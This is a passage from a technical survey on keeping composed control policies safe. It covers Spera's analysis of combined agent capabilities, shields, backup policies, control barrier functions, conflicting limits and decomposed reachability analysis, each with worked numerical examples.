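The theorem shows that safe parts can make an unsafe system, not that they usually do. It also counts a pair of agents as unsafe if they could leak something, even if their policies never would. Checking components individually can sometimes guarantee a safe system, so Spera overstates the case in concluding that it cannot, however carefully engineers design the components. For example, if engineers forbid every component from reading customer records, no combination can leak them under the rule above. The shared safe set for options works the same way, because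 each option passes a stricter test than being safe on its own route. The drawback is that the agents lose a capability that might have been useful.

Engineers can instead check the combined set. Computing its closure takes time roughly proportional to the total size of the rules, so it is fast even for a long list. However, the check uses only the rules on that list, so it would miss an interaction between two tools that the engineer did not know about.

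Spera also proposes listing the smallest unsafe sets in advance, so that a program can quickly reject any team whose capabilities include one of them. The paper states that deciding whether a given set belongs on this list is coNP-complete, a class of problems with no known fast solution. This can't be right unless every problem in that class has a fast solution, because a program can test a set of ten capabilities with eleven closure calculations, one for the full set and one with each capability removed. Listing all the sets is harder because their number can grow exponentially with the number of capabilities.

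Spera examined 900 sequences of tool use from two public datasets to find out how often such rules occur. In 42.6% of them, at least one step needed several earlier capabilities together, as when a travel agent needs both a flight and a hotel booking before it can issue an itinerary. This figure does not measure how many of these sequences led to harm. An automatic rule identified the prerequisites in one of the datasets, and results from two more datasets are still to come. Spera works at Minerva CQ, and a provisional patent covers the paper's methods, so independent tests of their practical value would be especially useful.

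## Can a safety filter around the combined policy supply the missing guarantee?

Engineers can also leave the combined policy unchanged and use a safety filter to check each action. Choi, Tomlin and colleagues explain in *When are safety filters safe?* (2025) that the filter overrides an action only when necessary, and then changes it as little as possible. The filter works the same way whether the action came from GPI, an option or an average. If it keeps the agent in a safe set, it provides the same benefit as having options share a safe set, but the source policies need not stay in that set themselves.

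A filter can supply the missing guarantee for a state-wise constraint on a machine that engineers understand well. But a filter that enforces several limits at once can fail much as a combination of policies can.

### Shields, backup policies and barriers

A shield works from a finite model that lists every state each action might lead to. Engineers delete the forbidden states, then delete any state where every action might lead to a deleted one, and repeat the second step until no such states remain. Every state left in the model has at least one action that is certain to keep the agent within the model's remaining states, and the shield allows only such actions.

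Suppose a trolley moves along a row of cells towards an edge. At each step it can change its speed by at most 1, and then it moves a number of cells equal to its new speed. At speed 2 with no free cells left, every choice takes it over the edge, so the first round deletes that state. At speed 3 with 2 free cells, the trolley's best choice is to brake to speed 2, which uses both cells and leads to the deleted state, so the second round deletes this state too. The contracts of Adalat and colleagues apply the same idea to a team.

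If there are too many states to list, the filter can rely on a backup policy, also called a recovery or guide policy, that is safe from a known region. The filter simulates the proposed action followed by the backup policy. If the simulated run stays within the limits and ends in the known region, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the backup policy takes over. The warehouse trolley's backup policy is full braking, which slows it at 1 metre per second squared. At 3 metres per second, it needs 4.5 metres to stop. With 5 metres left before the edge, the filter lets it cruise for another 0.1 seconds, which leaves 4.7 metres. Another 0.1 seconds would leave 4.4 metres, too little to stop, so the filter starts braking and the trolley stops 0.2 metres from the edge.

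The third kind of filter uses a control barrier function, or barrier for short. This is a function $h(x)$ of the state $x$ that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. The filter requires

$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x))$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes under action $u$, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The safety margin may shrink, but more slowly as it gets smaller, so it never becomes negative. If the composed policy proposes $\pi(x)$, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the nearest action that meets the requirement:

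$$\min_u \lVert u - \pi(x)\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x))$$

*Composing Control Barrier Functions for Complex Safety Specifications* (Molnar and Ames, 2023) gives an explicit formula for the filter's output when there is one barrier. Suppose a robot chooses its velocity directly and is 2 metres from a wall. If $h$ is the distance to the wall and $\alpha(h) = h$, the robot may approach the wall at no more than 2 metres per second. If the policy proposes 3 metres per second towards the wall and 1 along it, the filter reduces the speed towards the wall to 2 and leaves the speed along it unchanged.

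A barrier is valid only if, in every state it allows, some available action keeps the machine safe. The warehouse trolley can't change its speed instantly, so distance to the edge alone is not a valid barrier. At 3 metres per second and 0.1 metres from the edge, the distance is still positive, but the trolley can no longer stop in time. A valid barrier is $\sqrt{2d} - v$, where $d$ is the distance to the edge and $v$ is the speed. It reaches zero when the trolley has just enough room to stop.

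| Filter | What engineers need | What happens to an unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| Shield | A finite model of every state each action might lead to | The agent must choose another |
| Backup policy | A simulator, and a policy with a region where it is known to be safe | The backup policy takes over |
| Barrier | Equations for how actions change the state, and a valid function $h$ | The filter substitutes the nearest safe action |

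The action checks for language-model agents resemble these filters but have no model of the dynamics behind them.

### When two limits conflict

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second towards a wall 10 metres away. To stop in time, it needs a deceleration of at least $10^2/(2 \times 10) = 5$ metres per second squared. Another car is close behind and will hit it if it brakes at more than 3 metres per second squared, so the car can meet either limit but not both.

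If the brakes can reach 8 metres per second squared, the car can stop from this speed in only 6.25 metres, so it is well inside the safe set for the wall. It is also inside the safe set for the car behind, since driving on at a steady speed avoids a collision with that car, yet it is certain to collide with one or the other. To avoid both collisions, it should have started braking 16.7 metres from the wall.

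A system may be unable to stay in the intersection of two safe sets. Each set is control-invariant, so from any state in both sets, some action keeps the system in the first and some action keeps it in the second, but there may be no single action that does both. If a single known policy keeps the system in each set, following that policy keeps it in both.

Molnar and Ames, and also *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025), give a test for whether limits that are linear in the action conflict in a given state. Each limit is multiplied by a non-negative number, chosen so that the action cancels when the limits are added. A safe action exists only if what remains is non-negative for every such choice of numbers. For the car, with braking $b$, the limits are $b - 5 \ge 0$ and $3 - b \ge 0$. Adding them gives $-2 \ge 0$, which is false, so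 no safe action exists.

### The same problem in reachability analysis

The computation needed for Hamilton-Jacobi reachability grows exponentially with the number of state variables. *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi-based Guaranteed Safety Analysis via System Decomposition* (Chen, Herbert and Tomlin, 2016) puts the practical limit at about five variables. Researchers therefore often split a system into smaller subsystems, calculate the states from which each subsystem cannot avoid danger (its danger set), and combine the results.

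This can go wrong at what researchers call leaking corners. *Threshold Strategy for Leaking Corner-Free Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability with Decomposed Computations* (He, Mariappan and colleagues, 2025) explains that the combined values can differ from those of the full system and may fail to guarantee safety in some states. The car is in such a state. It is outside the danger sets for both the wall and the car behind, so joining the two sets would class it as safe.

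Whether the error occurs depends on how the hazards combine. Suppose danger means being in region 1 *or* region 2. Danger is then unavoidable from a state where some actions lead to region 1 and all the others lead to region 2. Neither subsystem's calculation would reveal this. He and colleagues call the cause "control inconsistency" in their poster on the method.

Now suppose danger means being in region 1 *and* region 2 at the same time. For example, a car hits a rectangular obstacle only if its east–west and north–south positions are both within the obstacle's range. A state is doomed if every action leads to both regions, which is the same as saying that every action leads to region 1 and every action leads to region 2. Chen, Herbert and Tomlin prove that the danger sets then combine without error, even if the subsystems share some variables. *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes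 for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (2016) notes that the system then needs to avoid danger in only one subsystem.

A condition proved by He and colleagues must hold wherever a corner leaks. They use it to find the states where a leak is possible and correct the values there, without repeating the calculation for the full system. Jiang, Arfvidsson and colleagues (2024) check for leaking corners in plans for longer tasks before the system relies on the plan.

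Another approach accepts a larger danger set than necessary. Li and Chen (2019), in *Guaranteed-Safe Approximate Reachability via State Dependency-Based Decomposition*, let each subsystem treat the variables it lacks as disturbances that always take their worst values. They prove that the result never classes a doomed state as safe, although it may reject some safe ones. For a six-variable model of a flying robot with 50 grid points per variable, the full calculation stores about 16 billion values, while their method stores on the order of 125,000.

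### Barriers that leave room for each other

Breeden and Panagou (2022), in *Compositions of Multiple Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints*, show how two barriers that are each valid alone can conflict. In one version of their example, a robot moves straight into a corner where two walls meet at about 106 degrees. It can accelerate at up to 1 metre per second squared along each of two axes, forwards or backwards and left or right. The barrier for the left wall relies on the robot accelerating backwards and to the right, while the barrier for the right wall relies on it accelerating backwards and to the left. Together the barriers allow the robot to be moving at 1 metre per second when it is 0.29 metres from the corner. But it can't accelerate left and right at once, and with backward acceleration alone it needs 0.5 metres to stop.

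Their remedy is to design each barrier as if the robot had less acceleration than it does, which leaves some in reserve when a second barrier applies. In the 106-degree corner, the new barriers keep the robot at least 0.60 metres away at that speed, and there is always an action that satisfies both.

The proof requires that the barriers do not interfere, meaning the control direction that best satisfies one never works against the other. Two walls satisfy this condition if they form a corner of 90 degrees or wider. In a corner of about 77 degrees, the weakened barriers still allow a distance of 0.48 metres, slightly less than the robot needs. Breeden and Panagou solve this by adding a third barrier that limits the robot's speed towards the corner.

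They also describe an algorithm for harder cases, which finds the states where barriers conflict, adds a barrier to exclude them, and repeats until no conflicts remain or the safe set is empty. In a simulation of a spacecraft that had to keep an instrument pointed away from two directions, the algorithm found two clusters of conflicting states and added one barrier for each. It is not guaranteed to finish, and finding the conflicts takes a lot of computation in systems with many variables.

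### Certifying a whole region in advance

A test in the car's current state finds the conflict too late, when no safe action is left. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, certify a whole region of states before the system runs. They group the limits, including the machine's own, that act on the same combination of controls, so that each limit in a group is a lower or upper bound on one number. If the groups are independent and the machine can vary each number separately, a safe action exists exactly when the largest lower bound in each group is no higher than the smallest upper bound.

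When the system and its limits are both linear, checking this for every state in a region is a linear program, a standard problem that computers solve quickly. The same program can find barrier settings that prevent conflicts, or show that the method allows none.

For the car, suppose the upper limit on braking is always 3, and the filter requires a distance of at least $v/0.3$ from the wall. This is about 3.3 seconds of travel. With both settings of a standard linear barrier at 0.3, the car must brake at

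$$b \ge 0.6v - 0.09d$$

or more. Within the permitted region, the right-hand side is at most $0.3v$. The wall therefore never requires braking above 3 as long as the speed is at most 10 metres per second, and the two limits never conflict. However, the car has to stay 33 metres from the wall at that speed, twice the distance it really needs.

Adjusting a barrier cannot help if the machine has no way to stay within the limits. *On the Degree of Safety* (2026) considers a vehicle with limited acceleration between two walls, and advises engineers whose barrier has no safe actions left to check whether the vehicle can stay within the limits at all before they adjust the barrier.

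### Combining barriers by logic

Some requirements offer a choice. To avoid a rectangular obstacle, a robot has to be to its left, to its right, above it *or* below it, and it need not satisfy all four. Molnar and Ames combine such requirements into one function. The maximum of several barriers expresses "or", and the minimum expresses "and". Both have sharp corners where the action could jump, so Molnar and Ames use smooth versions. For "or" with $N$ barriers,

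$$h(x) = \frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\kappa h_i(x)}\Big) - \frac{b}{\kappa}$$

where a larger $\kappa$ gives a closer fit to the true maximum and $b$ is a safety buffer.

The buffer is needed because the smooth version is higher than the true maximum. Suppose the robot has cut 0.2 metres into a corner of the obstacle, so the two nearest barriers are at −0.2 and the other two are low enough to ignore. With $\kappa = 2$ and no buffer, the formula gives +0.15 and wrongly classes the position as safe. With $b = \ln 2$ it gives −0.2. Molnar and Ames prove that $b = \ln N$ is always enough.

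Putting two conflicting limits into one function doesn't remove the conflict. Where braking improves one barrier as fast as it worsens the other, no amount of braking improves the combined function. The definition of a barrier used here also allows actions of any size, so engineers have to check separately that a real machine is strong enough to perform the actions required.

### Joining safe sets

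It is easier to guarantee that a system stays in the union of two sets than in their intersection. If the system can stay in each set, it can stay in the union by following the controller for whichever set it is in. *SafeSpace* (Ong, van Wijk and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to join several small safe sets into a larger one.

If each source policy in a library is safe from a known region, the filter can use it as a backup there and allow any action that leads to a state in at least one of these regions. The delivery robot could then drive anywhere from which either the north policy or the south policy would still bring it home safely, but not into the canal. The zero-cost restriction on the option keyboard works the same way. Adding policies to the library can enlarge the area where the agent may move, but never shrinks it.

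Switching between backup policies can make the system move jerkily, so Ong and colleagues build a single filter whose output changes continuously. The filter ignores the barrier of any set the system is outside. But the proof requires that wherever sets overlap, some action satisfies all their barriers at once, so conflicting limits are again a problem. If no such action exists, the union of the sets is still safe, but the system may have to switch between controllers to stay in it.

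In their first simulation, a satellite had to keep its heat shield within 80 degrees of a fixed direction while following commands that would repeatedly have taken it past that limit. With five backup policies, each steering it to a different orientation, the satellite stayed safe and could follow the commands up to the limit. With only one backup policy, it could not reach the limit.

The second simulation placed a spacecraft around the asteroid Bennu. The spacecraft had to stay outside a field of debris and within 1,225 metres of the asteroid's centre, with thrusters so weak that changing its speed by 1 metre per second would take over an hour. Every filter tested kept it within these limits. The one that joined four safe sets and extended each with a backup policy followed the desired orbit most closely. Both simulations used an exact model, and the filter checked each predicted run only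 at regular intervals, assuming that nothing went wrong in between.

### Skills with built-in barriers

Engineers can build a filter into each skill instead of putting one around the whole agent. *HMARL-CBF* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, 2025) does this for teams of vehicles. A higher-level policy chooses a skill for each vehicle, and the skill finds its next action by solving a small optimisation problem with a barrier for every nearby vehicle or obstacle. Learning adjusts the problem's objective and how cautious the barriers are, but it does not remove the barriers, so they also apply during training.

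Their theorem states that the team is safe if every vehicle satisfies its barriers at every step. The proof assumes that the vehicles start within the limits and that some action satisfies all the barriers. The second assumption fails for the car between the wall and the vehicle behind, and it may well fail in dense traffic.

Ahmad and colleagues tested the method in five simulated road layouts, including a motorway slip road, and in tasks where agents sensed their surroundings with lidar. They report success and safety rates of at least 95%, better than the methods they compared it with. This is a strong result for crowded roads, but a guarantee that held in every run would have prevented all crashes. One possible cause of the failures is that new vehicles appeared as soon as others finished, perhaps too close to traffic to satisfy the starting assumption. The higher-level reward also includes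 a penalty for violations, which would be unnecessary if the barriers always held.

### What the filter costs the agent

A filter can leave an agent stuck, which Choi and colleagues list among the known drawbacks of barriers. If the robot's goal is directly behind the wall, the composed policy keeps selecting forward motion. The filter slows the robot as it approaches, but nothing steers it around the wall. The source policies' values don't account for the obstacle, which is also why Rietz and colleagues' agent got stuck inside an arch. Retraining the values can solve the problem, but it gives up part of the saving from reusing policies.

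Correcting an action after GPI has chosen it also removes the guarantee on reward. At the railway junction, GPI chooses the shortcut. If the nearest safe action is to stop, the filter stops the robot and it earns nothing, although the south path would earn 2.

It is better to filter first and let GPI choose among the remaining actions. The robot then takes the south path. The GPI theorem still holds if the filter removes none of the actions the source policies would take. With continuous actions, the agent can filter candidates drawn from its source policies, as in Liu and Ahmad's method.

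Choi and colleagues also show that a filter can enforce its limit while another variable in the system grows without bound. For example, if a steady wind pushes a robot towards a wall, the filter could keep the robot away by running a motor continuously. The motor could then overheat because the barrier doesn't include its temperature. Choi and colleagues give conditions under which the rest of the system stays bounded, and advise engineers to check them for each barrier.

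### When the model is wrong

Every guarantee in this section depends on a model. Suppose a filter uses a model in which a car can brake at 8 metres per second squared, but on a wet road the car can brake at only 5. If the car approaches a wall at 10 metres per second, the filter does not brake until the wall is 6.25 metres away. The car then hits the wall at $\sqrt{100 - 2 \times 5 \times 6.25} \approx 6.1$ metres per second, even though the filter worked as designed.

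Engineers can instead design for the worst plausible road and start braking at 10 metres even when the road is dry. Ahmad and colleagues point to similar barriers that allow for errors in the model. Such a margin protects against errors up to a known size, but not against a hazard that nobody included, such as a canal missing from the map.

The model that a filter needs can still be easier to obtain than safe source policies. It has to describe how the machine moves, and this doesn't change with the objective, so engineers can check the model once and reuse it with every composed policy.

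### Adding the remaining budget to the state

A filter that uses only the current state cannot enforce a limit on total cost, because the state at the second road does not record whether the delivery robot crossed the first.

As Wachi and colleagues show, making the remaining budget $z$ part of the state turns the limit on the total into a state-wise constraint, $z \ge 0$. The filter also has to make sure that the agent can finish with what is left. Let $m(s)$ be the lowest total cost that the agent can guarantee from state $s$ onwards. The filter allows an action $a$ only if, for every state $s'$ it might lead to,

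$$c(s,a) + m(s') \le z$$

If a robot has 30 units of charge and needs 25 to return from its next position, it may use at most 5 to get there. If the agent starts with $z \ge m(s)$, it always has at least one permitted action, because it can follow the plan that achieves $m(s)$.

In a deterministic environment, the filter can replace the true minimum $m$ with the lowest total cost of any source policy from $s'$, because the agent can guarantee that cost by following that policy. In the two-road example, the budget is 1. Policy A incurs no further cost from the second road onward, so the filter allows the first crossing. That leaves a budget of 0, so the filter blocks the second. The robot earns 1, the most possible within the budget.

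This limit applies to every run, so the filter would forbid an action that costs 0 or 2 with equal probability, even though the action meets a budget of 1 on average. Learned cost values usually predict averages too, so they can't safely replace $m$ in a random environment.

*A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Framework with Soft Constraints for Safety-Critical Systems* (2025) also adds a variable to the state, which serves as a budget for breaking a soft constraint. It proves that a larger budget never shrinks the set of states from which the system can complete its task. But each extra variable requires more computation. Tracking the remaining budget at 50 levels makes a grid 50 times larger, and adding a second budget with 50 levels makes it 2,500 times larger than the original.

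With two budgets, the limits can conflict again. Suppose a robot has 3 units of charge left and has used up its allowance for noise. A quiet route home needs 5 units of charge, and a noisy one needs 2. The robot can still meet either budget alone, but no route meets both.
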